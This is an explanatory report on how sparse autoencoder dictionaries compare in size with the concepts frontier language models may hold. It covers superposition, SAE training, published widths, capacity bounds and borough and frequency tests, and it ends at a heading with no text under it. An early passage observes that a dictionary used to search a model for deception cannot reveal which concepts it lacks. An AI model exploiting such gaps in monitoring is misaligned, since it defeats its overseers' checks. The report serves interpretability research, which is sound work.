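# The scale gap between sparse autoencoder dictionaries and the concepts in frontier language models

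## What the dictionaries are and how large they have become

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a mixture of a few patterns from a long list, called a dictionary. People can name many of the patterns, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. The largest dictionaries with a published size hold 16 to 34 million patterns. OpenAI and Anthropic, which trained them, both said in 2024 that these dictionaries were far from complete, and OpenAI thought that a full map of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) might take billions or trillions of patterns.

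The difference between those figures is the scale gap, and it limits what a dictionary can be used for. Someone who uses a dictionary to search a model for signs of deception can find only patterns that have entries, and can't tell from the dictionary alone which entries are missing. Nobody can count a model's concepts directly, so all the evidence on the size of the gap is indirect.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

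A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, which is similarly hard to decode. The model is a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately.

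The residual stream is a running vector, one per token, that each layer reads from and adds its output to. In Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 4,096 entries. Because it accumulates the earlier layers' outputs, a snapshot taken partway through the model holds much of what the model has computed so far. Most of the large dictionaries describe such snapshots.

Neurons, the single entries in an MLP's hidden layer, make poor units for describing a network because a typical one fires in several unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with SAE patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The team drew 100 of each at random, had another model (Claude 3 Opus) write an explanation of each one, and then had it predict from the explanation where the neuron or pattern would fire on text it had not seen. The SAE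 patterns were significantly more interpretable. Most also didn't duplicate a neuron from an earlier layer, since for 82% of the patterns the team sampled, no such neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the pattern. The interpretability test measures how well a short description predicts activity, so it favours patterns that people find easy to describe and doesn't establish that the network computes with them.

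The usual explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts is superposition. Suppose a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but it has many more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use those if it still works with some interference between them.

Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features in only two dimensions. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two features are on at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore depends on few features being on together, which is plausible for language, since hardly any of the things a model has learned about are relevant to a given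 word.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) break the hypothesis into four claims: activations decompose into independent features; each feature is a vector whose direction identifies it and whose length gives its strength; only a few features are active at a time; and there are more features than dimensions. They acknowledge published counterexamples but keep the hypothesis as a useful framework, and the field treats it in roughly the same way.

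### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, then finding the features is a matter of finding a long list of directions such that every activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. An SAE looks for that list with two layers of its own. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ entries and computes $F$ new numbers, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

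Each $i$ is one latent, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it fires. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent stays off unless $\mathbf{x}$ points far enough along that latent's encoder direction. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector. It holds one direction per latent and adds them up, each weighted by how strongly its latent fires:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

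Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text, where $\ell_i$ is the length of latent $i$'s decoder direction:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is a penalty on latent activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct the vector very well by activating thousands of latents for every token, but this would explain nothing. The second term includes the decoder length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

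Templeton and colleagues used this version. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. TopK fixes the sparsity in advance and avoids the penalty's side effect of pushing all activations towards zero. Google DeepMind's dictionaries use a third rule, JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its activation exceeds a threshold learned separately for that latent.

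The dictionary is the full set of latents, and its width is $F$. Sparsity, written L0, is the average number of latents active on one token. It was below 300 for all the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. A latent is dead if it never fires over a large sample of text, and live otherwise.

All three training rules reward an SAE for reconstructing vectors using few directions at a time, and none refers to meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that do this well are also the ones the model uses, but Templeton and colleagues say they have no ground truth to check this against.

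### Concepts, features and latents

Much of the confusion over the scale gap comes from using one word for three things. A concept is something a person can name and that the model can answer questions about correctly, such as a London borough. A feature is a direction in activation space that the model uses to represent something, though researchers dispute whether features are discrete enough to count. A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, which the SAE's makers hope will match a feature. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 publications often also call latents "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latents" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from what the model is thought to contain.

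Latent number 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary matches a single concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, about as well as any latent anyone has shown. It fires on mentions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues forced the latent to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Yet even this match isn't one to one, so the number of latents can't be taken as the number of concepts. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", they list four other latents among the most active: one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

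The dictionaries also lack latents for some concepts that the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet can list the London boroughs, but its largest dictionary has latents for only some of them. The model represents the others somehow, perhaps as features that the SAE failed to isolate or as combinations of more general features. Even a latent with a good label may fire on only part of what the label covers. Templeton and colleagues showed for selected latents that strong firing reliably indicates the concept. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its label, which is the more relevant measure for coverage.

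### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, such as attention heads, neurons or latents, and the connections between them that performs a particular task. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and removed individual latents to see which ones shifted the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five that mattered most were latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which looks very much like a chain of reasoning from the player to the team to the state. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and it identifies only the components. A full account would add the connections and test whether the proposed circuit, run on its own, reproduces the model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. A circuit built from latents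 can only include those in the dictionary, so it will lack any that the dictionary is missing.

Work on circuits often uses the transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents stand in for a step of computation, while an SAE's latents describe a state. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all of a model's MLP layers together. Each latent reads at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer model as groundwork for applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

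### Published sizes

Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet all describe the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The share of dead latents rose with width, from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, around 12 million. OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 describes a layer five-sixths of the way through the model and has 16 million latents, of which 7% are dead. It is about half as wide as Anthropic's largest but has more live latents.

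Both laboratories count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. This rule is slightly too strict for this purpose, since a good latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually fail it. But rarity probably explains little of the 65% dead rate. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, but only 7% when they initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and added a loss term that gets dead latents firing again. This suggests that most dead latents result from failures of training.

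Open dictionaries come in suites that cover many sites in a model, with a modest dictionary at each. He et al. trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 at four sites in each of 32 layers, for a total of about 21 million latents. *Gemma Scope* (2024), from Google DeepMind, has more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, with more than 30 million latents in total. Its successor for Gemma 3 includes widths of up to 1 million, but only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. Everywhere else, the widest SAE has about 256,000 latents.

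The interpretability company Goodfire has worked on much larger open models. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. The configuration file in *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* lists an input of 7,168 numbers and an expansion factor of 4 for the mathematics SAE, so it has 28,672 latents. Examples from the general reasoning SAE include latents numbered as high as 24,186, so it has at least that many.

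| Model | Year | Where the dictionaries sit | Width of one dictionary | Total over all dictionaries | Live latents, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (smallest) | 2024 | Residual stream, middle layer | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | about 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (medium) | 2024 | Same layer | 4.2 million | 4.2 million | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (largest) | 2024 | Same layer | 33.6 million | 33.6 million | about 12 million |
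| GPT-4 (largest) | 2024 | Residual stream, one layer, 5/6 through | 16 million | 16 million | about 15 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | All 32 layers, four sites each | 32,000 or 128,000 | about 21 million | dead latents rare |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B, parts of 27B) | 2024 | Every layer and sublayer of the two smaller models | 16,000 to 1 million | more than 30 million | – |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | 2025 | Every layer and sublayer | 16,000 or 256,000; 1 million at four layers per model | – | – |
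| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | MLPs of all layers, cross-layer transcoder | about 30 million, shared among the layers | about 30 million | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (mathematics) | 2025 | Layer 37 | 28,672 | 28,672 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2026 | One layer | – | – | – |

The two columns of sizes measure different things, and press releases tend to quote whichever is larger. All 33.6 million latents of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary are available to describe a single vector at a single layer. Of the 21 million for Llama-3.1-8B, at most about 128,000 are available for any one vector. Totals can also count the same feature several times, because a feature that persists in the residual stream can appear in the dictionaries for layers 10 and 11 and again in the wider dictionary at each layer. *Gemma Scope* acknowledges that many of its latents probably overlap. The Claude 3.5 Haiku figure is also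 a total over layers, and it describes MLP computation. The best measure of how much of one layer a dictionary captures is its width at that layer, minus the dead latents. By that measure, the two dictionaries from 2024 are still the largest.

Larger models do not necessarily have wider dictionaries. Goodfire's mathematics dictionary for DeepSeek R1 is less than a thousandth as wide as Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet. Goodfire used it for a more limited purpose, to find and steer particular behaviours, and did not claim that it covered the whole model.

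### Dictionaries for the models of 2026

In February 2026 Goodfire moved on to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens in an overnight run and training an SAE on them. The post doesn't give the SAE's width. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens to train its SAE with 16 million latents, so a similar width here would be surprising, though the token count alone doesn't rule it out.

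On 23 February, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that his team had trained the largest SAEs to date, on thousands of chips, and had run attribution (tracing which latents influence an output) on frontier models. According to Blockchain.News' *Largest Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Thousands of Chips* (2026), the post pointed to *Scaling Monosemanticity* and to Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. The only dictionary size in the report is the 34 million of 2024. The report also summarises the papers inaccurately, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the gist of the post. Olah may have meant dictionaries that Anthropic has since built but not described, or the earlier ones in the table. Either way, the claim does not include a dictionary width for a 2026 model.

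Anthropic hasn't abandoned the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, includes work on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

### What the laboratories said about completeness

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) notes as a limitation that "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features" to fully map the concepts in frontier models. This report calls those features latents. One billion latents is about 60 times 16 million, and one trillion is about 60,000 times.

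Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did not believe they had found nearly all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even at the one layer they studied, and thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". They expected that finding all the features across all layers would take more compute than training the model did. Read literally, "orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100, which puts the total above 1 billion starting from live latents and above 3 billion starting from the full dictionary width. These totals fall at the bottom of OpenAI's range, but it would be a mistake to treat this as two measurements agreeing, because OpenAI shows no calculation behind its range and Anthropic says it has no estimate of how many features there are.

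The two statements date from May and June 2024. Neither publication includes a correction or a newer figure, but that is only weak evidence that either laboratory still holds the same view.

Anthropic qualified its statement with a doubt that OpenAI did not raise. After admitting that it would not know how to tell when it had all the features, it added in brackets, "if that's even the right frame!" A dictionary can fall short only if there is a fixed total number of features. If wider dictionaries keep dividing the same material into finer features, the total depends on the chosen level of detail, and "orders of magnitude short" describes that choice as much as it describes Claude 3 Sonnet.

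## How many features a layer could hold in theory

OpenAI's guess of billions or trillions of features is plausible only if a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions, because a residual stream has only thousands of dimensions. The widths of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet aren't public, so the calculations here use 8,192 dimensions, the width of an open model with about 70 billion parameters. How many features a layer can hold depends on what it has to do with them. Storing a billion features is easy, reading them back is harder, and computing new features from them is harder still.

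### Packing nearly perpendicular directions

Superposition needs directions that are nearly perpendicular. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The packing question is how many directions fit into $d$ dimensions if the cosine for every pair must be between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

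Picking the directions at random is good enough. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set each of a vector's $d$ entries to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by a coin flip. Every vector then has length exactly 1, and the cosine between two of them is an average of $d$ terms that are each +1 or −1 at random. With 8,192 terms the average is typically around 0.011 in size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray from zero, gives

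$$P(|\cos| > \varepsilon) \le 2\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$$

Among $n$ directions there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one pair breaks the limit is below $n^2 e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$. If that is less than 1, some sequence of coin flips must produce a set with no bad pair at all. Solving for $n$ gives the packing bound:

$$n < e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}$$

For $d$ = 8,192 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 the exponent is 20.48, and the bound guarantees about 784 million directions, or nearly 100,000 per dimension. Small changes in $\varepsilon$ have an enormous effect because it is squared inside an exponent:

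| Largest cosine allowed | Directions guaranteed in 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 167 |
| 0.08 | 490,000 |
| 0.09 | 16 million |
| 0.10 | 784 million |
| 0.11 | 58 billion |
| 0.12 | 6.4 trillion |
| 0.20 | about 4 × 10³⁵ |

The guarantee in the top row is useless because 8,192 dimensions already allow 8,192 exactly perpendicular directions. OpenAI's guess ranges from a billion features to a trillion, and going from the bottom of that range to the top means raising the limit $\varepsilon$ from about 0.101 to 0.116. Width matters just as much, because doubling $d$ squares the count. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, a model with 4,096 dimensions gets 28,000 directions and one with 16,384 gets about 6 × 10¹⁷.

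All of these numbers are minimums, and a better arrangement might fit more features. Garg and colleagues quote a 2003 theorem by Alon that limits the improvement. The exponent can grow by at most a factor of a constant times $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where the logarithm is 2.3 here and the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. This establishes the form of the growth but not the count, because even with a constant of 1, multiplying the exponent by 2.3 turns 784 million into 3 × 10²⁰.

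### Reading the features back

A cosine of 0.1 between two features causes little interference, but interference adds up over all the features that are active together. If 300 features are active at a strength of 1 and each has a cosine of +0.1 with the same inactive feature, a measurement along the inactive feature's direction reads 30 instead of 0. With random directions, the overlaps are mostly far smaller than 0.1 and largely cancel, leaving interference of around $\sqrt{300/8192}$, or 0.19. So the useful question is how many dimensions it takes to identify the active features when at most $k$ of the $n$ are active at once.

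Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, answered a version of this in the 2000s. Recovery is possible when

$$d > C\,k \ln(n/k)$$

for some constant $C$. The logarithm is there because that is roughly how much information it takes to say which $k$ of $n$ features are on. For $k$ = 300, about the upper limit of the sparsity that Anthropic reported for its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, and $n$ = one billion, the right-hand side is about 4,500 before the constant. For one trillion features it is about 6,600. Making the list a thousand times longer costs 46% more dimensions, whereas doubling the number active at once, from 300 to 600 of a billion, costs 91% more.

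Whether 8,192 dimensions are enough depends on the constant. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that recovery fails sharply below the threshold and that researchers have used this bound to estimate the capacity of superposition. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* puts the threshold for typical combinations at $d = 2k\ln(n/d)$, in geometric terms, where each face of a polytope stands for one combination of active features. With 300 active features, the threshold is about 7,100 dimensions for a billion features and 11,000 for a trillion. A layer 8,192 wide could handle about 350 active features out of a billion or 220 out of a trillion.

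These figures assume a very capable method for recovering features from the vector. The standard method searches through all the combinations of features that could have produced the observed vector and takes the one with the least total activity. A neuron in the next layer can't do this search, because it only takes one weighted sum of the vector and applies a cut-off.

The method used to read out features matters even in a single dimension, where one feature can be stored as a positive number and another as a negative number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if the two features are rarely on together, a ReLU for each sign recovers both almost perfectly, but no linear formula can explain more than half the variance of both. They add that seemingly conflicting bounds often assume different readout methods, distributions of feature strengths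 or permitted errors.

For a reader limited to one linear step, Garg and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions has to grow almost with the square of $k$ if the reading must come out right for every possible combination of $k$ features. That is a harsh requirement, since it includes the unluckiest combination, in which all the interference happens to point the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asked instead for a reading that is right with high probability on one given combination, and found that growth proportional to $k$ is enough. Without noise, his condition is

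$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\tau^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

where $\tau$ is the largest error allowed on any feature and $\delta$ is the chance that some feature exceeds it. The formula assumes that the directions are random and independent of one another, and that the feature strengths are at most 1 and don't depend on the directions.

The table applies the three conditions to the same layer. The linear rows use $\tau$ = 0.5, just enough to tell a feature at full strength from one that is off, and the middle row uses $\delta$ = 1%.

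| Reader | Dimensions that suffice for 300 active of a billion | The same, of a trillion | Active at once in 8,192 dimensions, of a billion | The same, of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, typical combination | 7,100 | 11,000 | 350 | 220 |
| One linear step, typical combination | 62,000 | 79,000 | 39 | 31 |
| One linear step, every combination | 30 million | 40 million | 4 | 4 |

In every row, the total number of features hardly affects the limit on recovery, so we can't use that limit to tell whether a layer holds a billion features or a trillion. The number of features active at once affects it a great deal, but nobody has measured that number independently of a dictionary. The figure of 300 comes from SAEs, whose makers control sparsity through the training penalty or set it directly.

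A layer may be able to use more than the roughly 40 features at a time given in the middle row. Weak features interfere much less than strong ones. A feature at a tenth of full strength adds a hundredth as much to the variance of the interference. The formula also requires all billion readings to be correct at once, a much stricter condition than a network needs if it reads only a few features with each neuron and tolerates some mistakes. I expect real models to take advantage of both facts, though the bound accounts for neither.

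A model may also be able to recover features that an SAE trained on it can't. Vompa points out that a standard SAE encodes in one step, while transformers can carry out iterative recovery over several layers. If they do, some features could be packed too densely for any standard SAE to recover, however wide. The argument rests on a proof that transformers can implement such algorithms, which doesn't show that language models have learned to.

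### Computing with features in superposition

Stored features are of little use to a model unless it can combine them into new ones. Theorists mostly study this with the logical AND, a feature that is on exactly when two others are both on. The obvious network uses one neuron for each pair.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a design that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. The value of "A and B" is read off by averaging all the neurons connected to both A and B. Some of these neurons may fire because of another pair, but when few features are on, this rarely happens to many of them at once, so averaging reduces the error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one layer of width $\sqrt{n}$ can compute the AND of every pair among $n$ features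 this way, even if the inputs are in superposition. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the number of readable outputs grows with the fourth power of the width.

Such a count includes many features that do nothing. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable when the inputs aren't in superposition. A probe can therefore find a concept in a network even though no later computation uses it. For the same reason, they suggest caution about how many SAE latents the model actually uses.

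The number is lower in networks with many layers. Each layer adds interference, which would build up if nothing removed it, so Hänni and colleagues put a clean-up layer between every two computing layers. The clean-up works for up to about $d^{1.5}$ features, which is about 740,000 per layer at a width of 8,192, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This figure is for one working design, and a better one could hold more.

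Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, supply an actual ceiling, and it comes from counting parameters. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any chosen list of $m$ ANDs, given suitable parameters. A single set of $m$ ANDs can be listed in $m!$ orders, and each order is a different function that needs its own parameter setting. Parameters totalling $B$ bits have only $2^B$ settings. Therefore

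$$B \ge \log_2(m!) \approx m\log_2 m$$

If the parameters have a fixed number of bits each and sit in $d \times d$ matrices, the number of features $m$ can't exceed about $d^2/\log d$. Adler and Shavit also construct a network whose width is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. In the packing bound, by contrast, the number of features grows exponentially with width.

One 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67 million parameters. At one bit per parameter, and with all constants set to 1, it could specify about 3 million ANDs. A whole model with 70 billion parameters at two bits each could specify about 4.4 billion. Specifying a trillion at two bits each would take 20 trillion parameters, twenty times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking has. The parameter count is therefore the only bound in this section that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's upper figure.

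The ceiling is consistent with the fourth-power result above. "Every pair" is one fixed list, so a network needs no parameters to record which pairs it computes, and random weights are enough. The ceiling applies to features that training has to select individually from a vast number of alternatives, which seems closer to what people mean by the concepts a model has learned. Features that share structure, such as the days of the year, would also need fewer bits each than the formula gives.

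The ceiling is strict partly because of how the problem is set up. The logarithm depends partly on treating differently ordered lists as different functions, but the order of features inside a network has no obvious importance. When Adler and Shavit drop the order and allow some errors, their proof only requires a number of bits proportional to $m$, which would raise the ceiling of 4.4 billion by a factor of about 30. Their construction assumes that only two input features are on at once. Extending it to $v$ active features multiplies the resources it needs by more than $2^v$, which is impractical for $v$ = 300. So it remains open whether a network could approach the ceiling under realistic conditions.

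In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give sharper figures for the width of the stored vector alone, allowing a separate readout unit for every AND. They assume random Gaussian directions and features that are either on or off, and require every pairwise AND to be correct. The width needed depends on the cut-off and the standard of accuracy. Making the average number of errors vanish can take more width than getting every AND right almost every time, because the ANDs share inputs and one unlucky draw can cause many errors at once.

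In the limit where $\ln k$ is negligible next to $\ln n$, their thresholds run from $2k\ln n$ to $16k\ln n$. That approximation is poor here because $\ln k$ is 5.7 and $\ln n$ is 20.7 for 300 active features out of a billion. The fuller formulas give 82,000 to 127,000 dimensions. At a width of 8,192, they allow between 21 and 38 active features, close to the 39 from Vompa's condition for reading single features, so computing the ANDs takes surprisingly little extra width beyond what reading the inputs requires.

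### Knowledge per parameter

Researchers have also measured how much a model's parameters can store. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts written as tuples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even after the weights were compressed to 8 bits each. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

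Converting bits into a number of features requires a guess about how many bits each feature takes, and the result depends heavily on that guess. In an online discussion of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, one participant assumed that a model with 70 billion parameters memorises about 6 billion bits and that each feature takes 12 bits, which gives 500 million features. Using 2 bits per parameter in the same calculation gives 12 billion. Facts are also different from features. The fact that Washington is the capital of the USA links things the model may already represent, and the model could store that link in its weights without any new direction in the residual stream.

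Another argument in the same discussion is that models seem able, in theory and in experiments on memorisation, to store a number of things roughly proportional to the square of the residual stream's width. For a width of 8,192, the square is 67 million, so a dictionary with 34 million latents would be about the right size. This rule of thumb is reasonable and agrees with Adler and Shavit's bound up to a logarithm, because a layer's parameter count also grows with the square of its width. But guesses at Claude 3 Sonnet's width in that discussion went up to 30,000, which would give 900 million. The rule also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality or whether the total is for one layer or the whole model.

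### Why capacity is a poor guide to the actual number

These formulas don't take language into account. The packing bound at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 allows 10³⁵ directions, far more than the number of words people have ever written, and a model can't learn distinctions that never appear in its training data. Training creates features that help predict text, and may leave most of the possible directions unused. The bound can therefore rule out estimates above it, but an estimate below it could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

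The formulas can also be too strict, because most of them assume that features are independent and equally important, and real features are neither. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and Vompa notes that giving such a pair similar directions can help a reader, because the interference then points towards the right answer. A model could also give common features directions with less interference and crowd the rare ones together, accepting more errors on the rare ones.

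Feature directions do not strictly have to be close to perpendicular. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a model writes a feature from the direction along which a later layer reads it. Each reading direction must be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other features, but the writing directions can be almost parallel to one another. Garg and colleagues construct such an arrangement by adding one long shared vector to every writing vector and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading vector. This makes both the writing and reading vectors much longer than 1. If all lengths are kept close to 1, the feature directions must again be nearly perpendicular.

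All the counts also assume that each feature is one direction with one strength. If a feature instead varies continuously along a curve (a manifold), the formulas have no rule for whether to count it once or once for each distinguishable point on the curve.

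## Searching the dictionary for concepts the model is known to have

Capacity formulas put only loose limits on how many features a layer could hold. A more direct approach is to list things a model demonstrably knows, look for a latent for each one, and count the misses. This gives a miss rate for the chosen set and shows what kind of concept tends to be missing. It can't give the total number of concepts, because nobody can list them all.

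### A test on London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues searched their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for specific concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations gave the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

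Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They concluded that the model probably contains many more features than they had found.

The 60% figure is rough, and the procedure could have made it too high or too low. A latent for a borough may exist but rank sixth or lower. In the example about Kobe Bryant and the capital of California, the latent for the Lakers mattered a great deal to the answer but was only the 70th most active across the prompt. The explanation can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary that picks out Italian subjects almost perfectly. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so the borough test would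 have counted it as a miss.

A latent can also pass the test without covering the whole concept. Kantamneni and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). One of their latents detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, and a rater who saw only its label would have counted the concept as found. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all.

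### Common concepts get latents first

To see which concepts were missing, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names that had few other common meanings and varied widely in frequency. They checked whether each dictionary had a latent for each concept, and how this related to the name's frequency in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or never did not. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

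In a dictionary with $N$ live latents, a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below $1/N$. When the team multiplied each frequency by $N$, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The shared curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale and rises gradually through the 50% point, so some rarer concepts also have latents.

The table applies the rule to the three dictionaries and extends it to the sizes OpenAI mentioned. The last column assumes a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration.

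| Live latents | A concept has about an even chance of a latent if it appears once in | Mentions in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens | 10 million |
| 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens | 3.7 million |
| 12 million | 12 million tokens | 830,000 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 1 billion tokens | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 1 trillion tokens | 10 |

A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has. If 65% of latents were again dead, the total width would have to be nearly 3 billion. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens could easily have learned such a concept, because it would appear about 10,000 times in the training data. A concept that appears once in a trillion tokens would appear only about ten times, which may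 not be enough for the model to learn it. This evidence, like the earlier limit based on parameter counts, makes the bottom of OpenAI's range much easier to defend than the top.

However, the rule gives the dictionary size needed to reach a concept of a given rarity. Getting from there to a number of concepts takes a further assumption about how many concepts there are at each frequency. Templeton and colleagues suggest, speculatively, a connection with Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a population is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one:

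$$f_n \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose that a dictionary's $N$ live latents represent the $N$ most common concepts. Under Zipf's law, the rarest of these has frequency $f_1/N$, where $f_1$ is the frequency of the most common concept. This falls in proportion to $1/N$, as the measured threshold does. The law explains the threshold's level less well. A threshold close to $1/N$ requires $f_1$ to be close to 1, so the most common concept would have to occur on nearly every token. "The", the most common English word, makes up only about one word in twenty. With that frequency as $f_1$, a dictionary with 12 million live latents should cover concepts that appear only once in 240 million tokens. Some latents fire far more often than any word, so an $f_1$ near 1 is possible, but the study doesn't establish it.

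If the law holds, about a billion concepts have a frequency above one in a billion, and the list has no natural end. The total therefore depends on how rare a concept can be before the model fails to learn it.

### How far the frequency rule can be trusted

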